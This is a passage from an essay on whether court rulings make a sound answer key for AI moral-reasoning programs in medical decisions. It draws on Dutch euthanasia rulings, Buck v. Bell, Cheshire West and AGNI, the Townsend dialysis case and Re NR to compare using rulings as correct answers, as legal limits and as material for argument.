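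For English medical cases, a tougher baseline would be to follow the advice of the court's independent expert. That rule matches the rulings on both E and BG, where Glover was the expert. A moral reasoner that doesn't agree with judges more often than this rule does may be adding nothing to the expert's report. The researchers should also ask some retired judges to decide from the same case papers, to get at least a rough idea of the highest agreement rate possible.

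A program's reasons need to be graded separately from its decisions. Before seeing the program's answer, lawyers and ethicists could list the facts they think decide the case. The researchers would then change those facts one at a time and check whether the program's answer changes when it should. For the Dutch program, they could remove only the signed declaration. If the program still recommended coercion, it would fail on that point even though it had matched the judge's decision.

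People should do this grading, although they will not always agree. Raina and colleagues also had three language models grade the reasoning. The models' scores for thoroughness were more consistent with one another than the students' scores were, but they correlated only weakly with the students' average (between 0.16 and 0.33). A panel of models would therefore produce consistent grades without much assurance that those grades were right.

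The hardest requirement to meet is having enough cases. The Court of Protection's first ten years produced 40 published capacity disputes, or about four a year. At that rate, a program would have to match every decision for more than seven years to rule out a true agreement rate below 90%, or for more than 11 years if it missed once. If it matched all 20 decisions in a five-year test, that would rule out only rates below 86%. By the end of those five years, the hospital's supplier would almost certainly have replaced the program.

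## Is a court's ruling a sound standard of what is right?

Passing such a test would show that a program decides as judges do. That is good for patients only if judges decide well and a legal ruling answers the moral question.

### Why defer to a judge?

When a family and a medical team disagree about whether a patient should stay on a ventilator, neither is likely to persuade the other. Both may still accept a judge's decision, because the judge hears both sides, has no stake in the result, gives public reasons and can be overruled by a higher court.

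In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for AI systems in general. They propose using law for part of alignment, the effort to make these systems act in line with human values. They write that the companies that build AI models now also mostly write the principles for them, with little public involvement. In a democracy that works properly, by contrast, people can comment on proposed rules, contact legislators and sit on juries. People who will never agree on whether an act is moral can often agree on a procedure for deciding whether it is lawful.

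Law is also more detailed than most ethical codes. Kolt and colleagues point out that a principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short examples to guide a model, whereas courts refine the meaning of a rule case by case. English medical law depends on this refinement because the Mental Capacity Act gives no weights. *When 'Sanctity of Life' and 'Self-Determination' clash* explains that the balance between a patient's own views and the sanctity of life has developed through case law. Case law is therefore one of the best sources of weights for someone building a moral reasoner.

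However, the builder may not find one consistent set of weights in judges' rulings. Coggon and Kong, in *From Best Interests to Better Interests?*, argue that the Act's principles cannot be reconciled. One protects unwise decisions, and another requires that decisions for an incapable person serve that person's best interests. If Coggon and Kong are right, judges must choose which principle to favour, and the weights in their rulings partly reflect those choices.

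Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether such choices are moral ones. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) uses their debate to compare judges with language models. A judge extends the pattern of past cases to a new one, much as a model extends the patterns in its training data. Sometimes several extensions fit the past cases equally well. H. L. A. Hart thought the judge must then balance competing interests. His critic Ronald Dworkin thought the judge should choose the interpretation that shows the law in its best moral light.

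One of Dworkin's examples is a mother who was at home when a road accident injured her family. She became mentally ill after seeing them in hospital about two hours later, and sued those responsible. English courts had already compensated relatives who saw an accident or reached the scene soon afterwards. Those rulings fitted both a rule that only people at the scene can claim and a rule that covers anyone whose illness was foreseeable. To choose between the rules, a judge has to ask which treats people more justly.

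If Dworkin is right, a ruling on a hard medical case is partly a moral judgement by someone with long practice in making them. Matching many such rulings would then be some evidence of moral skill. But Dworkin also requires a judge's interpretation of the law to fit earlier decisions, so a judge who inherits harsh precedents may have to give a harsher ruling than she would otherwise choose.

A program doesn't gain a court's authority by reproducing its decisions. People who lose a case may accept the ruling partly because a judge listened to them and answered their arguments. The people in a new dispute get no such hearing from a program trained on old rulings.

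### Lawful and right

Pontier and Hoorn noticed that their moral reasoner would treat euthanasia like any other autonomous decision about treatment, although many legal systems forbid it. If a coder scores a request for euthanasia as fully autonomous and counts the death as the greatest possible harm and loss of benefit, granting the request scores 1.74, the same as accepting the religious patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic.

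A Dutch doctor who acted on that score would commit no punishable offence if she met the conditions in the Dutch statute. An English doctor who did the same would be guilty of murder. If court rulings were the standard of right action, giving the same patient the same injection would be right in Amsterdam and wrong in London.

A defender of the legal standard can answer that laws change the circumstances in which a doctor acts. The Dutch statute requires an independent doctor to see the patient beforehand and a committee to review the death afterwards. In a country without these checks, even a doctor who is sure of one patient's wishes has reason to refuse, because other patients would be in danger if doctors acted on their own certainty. This is a good reason to obey the law, but it doesn't show that refusing was best for the patient. A program that ranks options by how right they are should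 treat these as separate questions.

Many rulings settle who may decide without saying what the decision should be. The ruling on the man with the gangrenous leg was about his rights, so a coder who enters it as "do not amputate" mistakes it for medical advice.

The law also leaves many choices open. In most of Pontier and Hoorn's six cases of refusal, a health worker could probably either try again or accept the refusal without breaking any law. The ethicists had a view on which was better, but a court would have had no reason to decide.

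### The sterilisation of Carrie Buck

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to allow Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. Officials said that her mother and baby daughter were feeble-minded too, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough".

Formally, the procedure had most of the virtues that make rulings attractive as a standard. Buck had a guardian and a lawyer, three courts considered her case, and the last of them published its reasons. But her lawyer called no witnesses, and historians later found that he was a former board member of the institution and a friend of the opposing lawyer. Buck had become pregnant after a relative of her foster parents raped her, and her daughter later made the honour roll at school.

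In Buck v. Bell (1927), the US Supreme Court ruled that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck against her will. A moral reasoner that matched the judges' decision would have approved the operation. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws like Virginia's.

The law has only partly corrected *Buck v. Bell*, so a program that follows current law could still go wrong. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising repeat offenders, and Virginia repealed its own statute in 1974, but the Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*. A program that discards only overruled precedents, as some of the formal models do, would keep it. To reject it, the program would need later statutes, later cases and the judgement of people outside the courts who think the ruling was monstrous.

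A stronger defence of judges is that the alternatives would have done no better. Many doctors and scientists of the 1920s supported sterilisation laws, so an answer key based on medical experts' views could have contained the same mistake. The objection therefore applies to any standard made up of respected people's past decisions.

It still matters more for court rulings, because they bind others and stay on record. The justice who disagreed with Holmes gave no reasons, so even a program trained on dissents would learn nothing from this one. Holmes has had a longer influence. Caputo notes that researchers who want AI systems to reason from past cases have quoted Holmes's remark that the life of the law has been experience rather than logic.

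Correcting a mistaken ruling also depends on people who are willing to say it is wrong. If clinicians and lawyers came to rely on programs that reproduce past rulings, they might hear that criticism less often, and later courts would have less reason to reconsider those rulings.

### One death and six rulings

Judges can also disagree about a single patient. In April 2016 a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Over the next four years, five bodies gave six rulings on the doctor's actions. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) describes all six.

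The woman was determined to avoid the fate of her mother, who had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her diagnosis she signed an advance directive, a document that sets out a person's wishes for when they can no longer decide. It asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home but was still somewhat competent. About a year before her death she changed this to "when I consider the time right". She often said at home that she wanted to die, but not yet. In the nursing home, when the geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things were not bad enough.

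The geriatrician relied on the directive. With the family's knowledge, she put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman woke during the procedure and tried to sit up, and her relatives helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the drug.

| Body | Question | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | Did the doctor meet the statute's conditions? | No. The directive was unclear, and she should have stopped when the patient had to be held down |
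| Regional disciplinary board | Did she meet the standards of her profession? | No. The board reprimanded her, partly for not trying to discuss her plan with the patient |
| Central disciplinary board | Was that decision correct? | Largely, but her fault was limited, so a warning was enough |
| District Court of The Hague | Was she criminally liable? | No. The directive expressed a serious wish, and she had no legal duty to check it with a patient who could no longer decide |
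| Supreme Court, criminal case | Had the District Court made a legal error? | No |
| Supreme Court, disciplinary case | Had the central board made a legal error? | Yes. The Court quashed its decision |

A researcher who added this case to a test set after the first three rulings would have recorded that the doctor acted wrongly. After the last three, the researcher would have had to change that entry, even though nothing about the patient or the doctor had changed.

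Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether the doctor committed a crime from whether she met her profession's standards. The District Court accepted that the profession's guidelines were stricter than the law, so she could meet the legal standard without meeting the professional one.

But the bodies also disagreed about whether a person's earlier wishes should govern her later self, which is a moral question with no obvious factual answer. The regional board held that people with dementia keep the right to refuse euthanasia, and it objected that the geriatrician would have gone ahead even if the woman had said no. The Supreme Court held that what a patient says after losing the ability to form a will on the matter does not automatically withdraw an earlier request.

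Appeals exist to settle such disputes, so perhaps the answer key should contain only the final ruling. That would give doctors a clear rule, which Buijsen agrees they needed, but he thinks both Supreme Court judgments are badly flawed. In the criminal case, the Court interpreted the statute using parliamentary papers about 20 years old. It did not mention the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, although its own procurator general had repeatedly raised fundamental rights. Following Dworkin, Buijsen argues that the Court should have found the reading that best fits Dutch law as a whole. He concedes that it may have done so, but thinks it did not show it.

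Even the final ruling doesn't establish which option a moral reasoner should rank first. Dutch law permits a doctor to grant a valid request for euthanasia but never requires it. Another doctor could lawfully have refused to act on this woman's directive. A program asked to choose between "proceed" and "do not proceed" could therefore give either answer and be consistent with the law.

### Two changes in 2026

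Two more examples arose in English law within months of each other. In one, Theis, the vice-president of the Court of Protection, refused on 17 February 2026 to hear the dispute over Robert Barnor's dialysis. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision six days later. Baker wrote that the law contains no exemption for "clinical decisions" and that every decision about an incapable adult's treatment has to be made in that person's best interests.

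Some lawyers are not sure that the senior judge made a legal mistake, so the reversal by three colleagues within a week may not show the appeal system working well. *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?*, a commentary on the specialist legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, points out that the appeal ruling fits badly with an earlier Supreme Court decision that people who lack capacity cannot demand more than people who have it. The appeal judgment also fails to mention the Court of Appeal's own 2011 ruling, which went the other way. Green Templeton College's *Decision making about life sustaining treatment for patients with severe brain injury* (2026) describes the judgment as apparently inconsistent with long-established principles, and reports that a workshop of intensive care doctors and other specialists had to change its plans to deal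 with it.

The hospital has appealed, and the UK Supreme Court's case page for *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)* lists a hearing on 12 and 13 January 2027. A program that sent every such dispute to court would have been wrong under Theis's ruling in February 2026 and right under Baker's a week later, and it could be wrong again after the Supreme Court rules.

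The ruling may matter less to the patient than the argument implies. Baker expected that the court would agree with the doctors in many of these cases, perhaps most, and might do so quickly. The ruling changes who makes the final decision and how a family can challenge a medical team, but it does little to settle whether dialysis was good for Barnor.

The other change affects far more people. Article 5 of the European Convention protects everyone from being deprived of liberty without a lawful procedure and access to a court. Many people with dementia or learning disabilities live under constant supervision, so courts need a test for when their care amounts to deprivation. In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the UK Supreme Court adopted what it called an acid test, under which a person who could not consent was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control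 and were not free to leave. Lady Hale, who led the majority, wrote that a gilded cage is still a cage. She wanted an independent check on the care of people who could not easily complain about it.

Seven justices unanimously overruled that decision on 2 June 2026, in a case brought by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland and known as AGNI. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists six errors in the majority's reasoning. The majority relied on the acid test alone, when judges must look at the person's whole situation, including the type, length, effects and manner of the restrictions. It treated a person's lack of objection as irrelevant to whether they were confined. It also disregarded how normal the setting was, the limits that came from the person's own condition, and the purpose of the restrictions. Finally, it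 wrongly assumed that anyone who lacks legal capacity is also unable to give valid consent.

In an invented example, a woman with a learning disability lives in a shared house where staff are always present and would stop her from moving out. She lacks capacity to choose where to live because she can't weigh up the alternatives, but she knows where she is and makes it clear that she is happy there. Under *Cheshire West* she was deprived of her liberty, so somebody had to authorise her care. Under AGNI she may count as consenting, in which case Article 5 no longer requires that safeguard.

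The old test would have been easy to program because it needed only a few yes-or-no facts. Under the new test, no single factor is decisive, so a program has to weigh them all. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the judgment took effect immediately, so a program built on 12 years of rulings under the old test would have become unreliable within a day.

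Neither test is obviously more humane. The old one protected people whose contentment others might have misread, while the new one gives more weight to the wishes of people without capacity. In the paragraphs quoted on the website, the court acknowledges charities' evidence that it can be hard to tell whether somebody agrees to their care, and it tells decision-makers not to infer consent when there is serious doubt.

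The Court overruled *Cheshire West* because the majority in that case had misread the rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, not because the old test had treated people badly. That is a proper reason for a court to change the law, but it gives a moral reasoner no new information about how supervised people ought to live.

AGNI weakens the common complaint that judges answer only the questions lawyers put to them, as happened in BG's case. The question referred to the Court in AGNI concerned only consent, but the justices decided they could not answer it without reconsidering the whole definition. Judges can therefore widen a question, although only some are senior enough to discard the old answer.

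The case was also unusual in that it did not decide any particular person's rights, so nobody can take the ruling to the European Court, according to 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers. Somebody who loses protection under the new test would have to bring their own case.

Kolt and colleagues count adaptability among the law's strengths, and a legal system that could never change would certainly be worse. But the legal standard changed between 1 June and 3 June 2026, while the life of the woman in the shared house stayed the same. If the rightness of her care depends on her life, that standard cannot be what makes her care right.

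### A child who survived

Sometimes the facts turn out differently even though the law hasn't changed. NR, a boy with a severe brain malformation, was three when he had two cardiac arrests in October 2023. He spent the next six months in intensive care, kept alive by a ventilator and fed entirely through a drip. His hospital asked the High Court for permission to withdraw the ventilator. His parents, who are deeply religious, believed that his life had value to him and opposed the application.

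Every medical witness expected NR to die soon after the ventilator was withdrawn. An independent doctor thought he would probably live for hours. The parents' own expert, the most optimistic, spoke of days or weeks. The judge, Poole, permitted the withdrawal in April 2024. On 8 May staff at a hospice took out the breathing tube, and NR began to breathe for himself. He went home in early June. By September he no longer needed the drip or a urinary catheter, he could sit in a chair with support, and his parents were taking him to the park.

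They went back to court to lift the remaining orders, which allowed doctors to withhold resuscitation and some other treatments. Poole (2024), in *Re NR (A Child)*, agreed to lift them all. He acknowledged that the predictions had failed but did not concede that his decision had been wrong. He had judged the ventilator too great a burden to continue even if NR died without it. He wrote that he would have hesitated less about withdrawing it if he had known that NR would survive.

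The parents disagree. They had said their son was stronger and more aware than the doctors thought, and they believe events proved them right. They were closer to the truth about his prospects than the witnesses were. But they had also wanted to keep him on the ventilator, and NR's life improved after he came off it.

The agreement rate doesn't measure whether a program's predictions were correct or how its advice would have turned out for the patient. A program that read the evidence in April 2024 and recommended withdrawing treatment would have matched the judge, and its advice would have turned out well for NR, but it would have relied on a false prediction. A program that recommended continuing treatment because NR might be stronger than he looked would have scored zero, even though it was right about the fact everyone else got wrong.

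Poole's defence of his decision is good. He found no sign that the experts had ignored evidence or misread the results, and nobody can decide on facts that are not yet known. Philosophers similarly distinguish the act that is best in fact from the act that is reasonable on the evidence. A ruling can be an excellent guide to the reasonable act even when it fails to identify the best one. A program that learns from rulings should likewise be judged by whether its answers are reasonable on the evidence, and its builders shouldn't describe its output as simply the right thing to do.

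The resuscitation order shows the danger of relying on a ruling after its facts have changed. Poole made it expecting NR to die within days. It still applied that summer, when NR was living at home, and a doctor noted in his records that he was not to be resuscitated or put back on a ventilator without direction from intensive care specialists or the court. The hospital later accepted that it would not have asked for such orders if he had been in his new condition. A program that treated the April ruling as current would have given the same instruction until September, even though the reason for it had ceased to apply in May.

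NR's survival was unusual, but failed predictions are not rare. Lantos, in *Survival After Court-Ordered Treatment Withdrawal*, cites a study by Boutillier of 164 babies whose doctors withdrew life support and expected them to die. 21% survived to leave hospital, and most of those were alive two years later. This figure doesn't give the odds for a four-year-old with NR's condition, but it suggests that courts should be careful when every witness is confident. Wheeler (2025), in *Surviving withdrawal of care*, suspects that uncertainty about prognosis surprises lawyers more than clinicians, although in this case the clinicians were surprised too.

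### Can an algorithm recommend what is best for a patient?

Better forecasts might have helped in NR's case, and Wade (2023), a critic of medical algorithms, thinks forecasting is the proper use for them. Wade's paper, *Artificial Intelligence algorithms cannot recommend a best interests decision*, responds to a proposal for a program that would predict the care an incapacitated patient would want.

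Wade writes that clinicians in many places ask the people who know a patient what the patient would decide, whereas under the Mental Capacity Act, on his reading, they ask how the patient would make the decision. The clinicians then have to work out whether this patient would accept the treatment, given its likely long-term result. That depends on the patient's wishes, values and ways of choosing. Wade concludes that an algorithm cannot recommend the decision, though it could improve the estimate of the likely result.

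On this view, a program could estimate for the court that a child like NR had, for example, a one-in-ten chance of surviving without a ventilator, but it could not determine whether that chance was worth taking. A high rate of agreement with past judges would not help settle that question, because those judges were deciding about other people with other values.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* is more optimistic. It observes that when doctors judge a treatment futile, they usually weigh many factors in a subjective and opaque way, and argues that AI could weigh the same factors more consistently. It also suggests that AI tools could help establish whether a treatment would serve the patient's own goals. METHAD, the program trained on 69 ethics cases, already has inputs for some of these goals, such as whether the patient prefers a longer life or a better one.

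Both sides would let a program use the patient's values if somebody could supply them, so they disagree less than it seems. Wade's argument is strongest when nobody can. NR was never able to express a view about living on a ventilator, and Arbuthnot found that Patricia had no values separate from her illness. In such cases, without the patient's own values, a program would have to rely on what was decided for other patients.

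A judge is also short of this information. The law required Poole to take NR's point of view, and his answer was partly a guess. But he heard from the parents, visited the boy in hospital and had to defend his guess in public. When he learned more, he could also explain which parts of his reasoning still held and which did not. A program that had only learned to reproduce his April order could not have given that explanation.

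### Three ways to use a ruling

The Dutch group treated court rulings as the correct answers. This is a sensible way to test whether a program can predict rulings, which a hospital's lawyers might find useful. As a test of moral judgement, it is flawed because it penalises a program for judging better than the court did. A program that opposed sterilising Carrie Buck would have been marked wrong, because the US Supreme Court allowed it. The researcher also has to choose which date's rulings to use, and in the Dutch dementia case the answer counted as correct depends on that choice.

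A ruling can instead limit what a program may advise. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a minimum standard for how an AI system should behave, to which other ethical standards can be added. A hospital program could first remove any option the law forbids, such as forcing treatment on a patient who has decision-making capacity and is not under compulsory psychiatric care, and then compare the remaining options.

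Using the law to rule out options does much less damage when the law permits something unjust. Virginia's statute allowed officials to sterilise Buck but did not oblige anyone to recommend it, so a program with decent values of its own could have obeyed the law and still advised against the operation. This limit does harm when the law forbids the better option or requires the worse one. A program could reduce that harm by reporting which options it removed and why, so that a clinician who thinks the law is wrong can at least see the conflict and take it to a lawyer, a court or a legislator.

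Somebody also has to decide which law sets the limit. Kolt and colleagues list choices that include the country, the area of law and the method of interpretation. An English hospital can settle most of these easily, but a chatbot that families consult from many countries would first need to establish where the patient is. When the law is unsettled, a program could look for an option that is lawful on either view. For instance, until the Supreme Court decides the Townsend case, a hospital that takes a dispute about dialysis to court breaks no rule whichever side wins. However, Baker himself acknowledged that these cases use very substantial medical and legal resources.

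The third use is to give people rulings as material for argument. A program could find the cases closest to a new patient's, set out the reasons on each side, and add what happened later. For NR, the entry would include the failed predictions and the lifted orders. For *Cheshire West*, it would include the six errors and Hale's reason for wanting an independent check, which still has some value even though the Court overruled her. Even *Buck v. Bell* would be useful, as a warning of what a procedure can approve while appearing careful.

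This takes more of the clinician's time and leaves them with the decision. It is also harder to test because there is no single answer to match, although McLaren's method of checking whether a program finds what an expert would find could be adapted. A program that chooses which six cases to show can influence a decision almost as much as one that announces a verdict. If it showed a family only rulings in which judges withdrew treatment, they might conclude that no court would listen to them.

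Using rulings as limits or as material avoids most of the objections to using them as an answer key, and the two uses can be combined. A Dutch doctor with a patient like the woman in The Hague could learn from the limits that the law permits but does not require euthanasia on a sufficiently clear directive. She could see from the six rulings where careful people disagreed and what the earlier doctor might have done differently, such as talking to the patient first. She would still have to decide how much it matters that her patient keeps saying "not now" when asked whether she wants to die.
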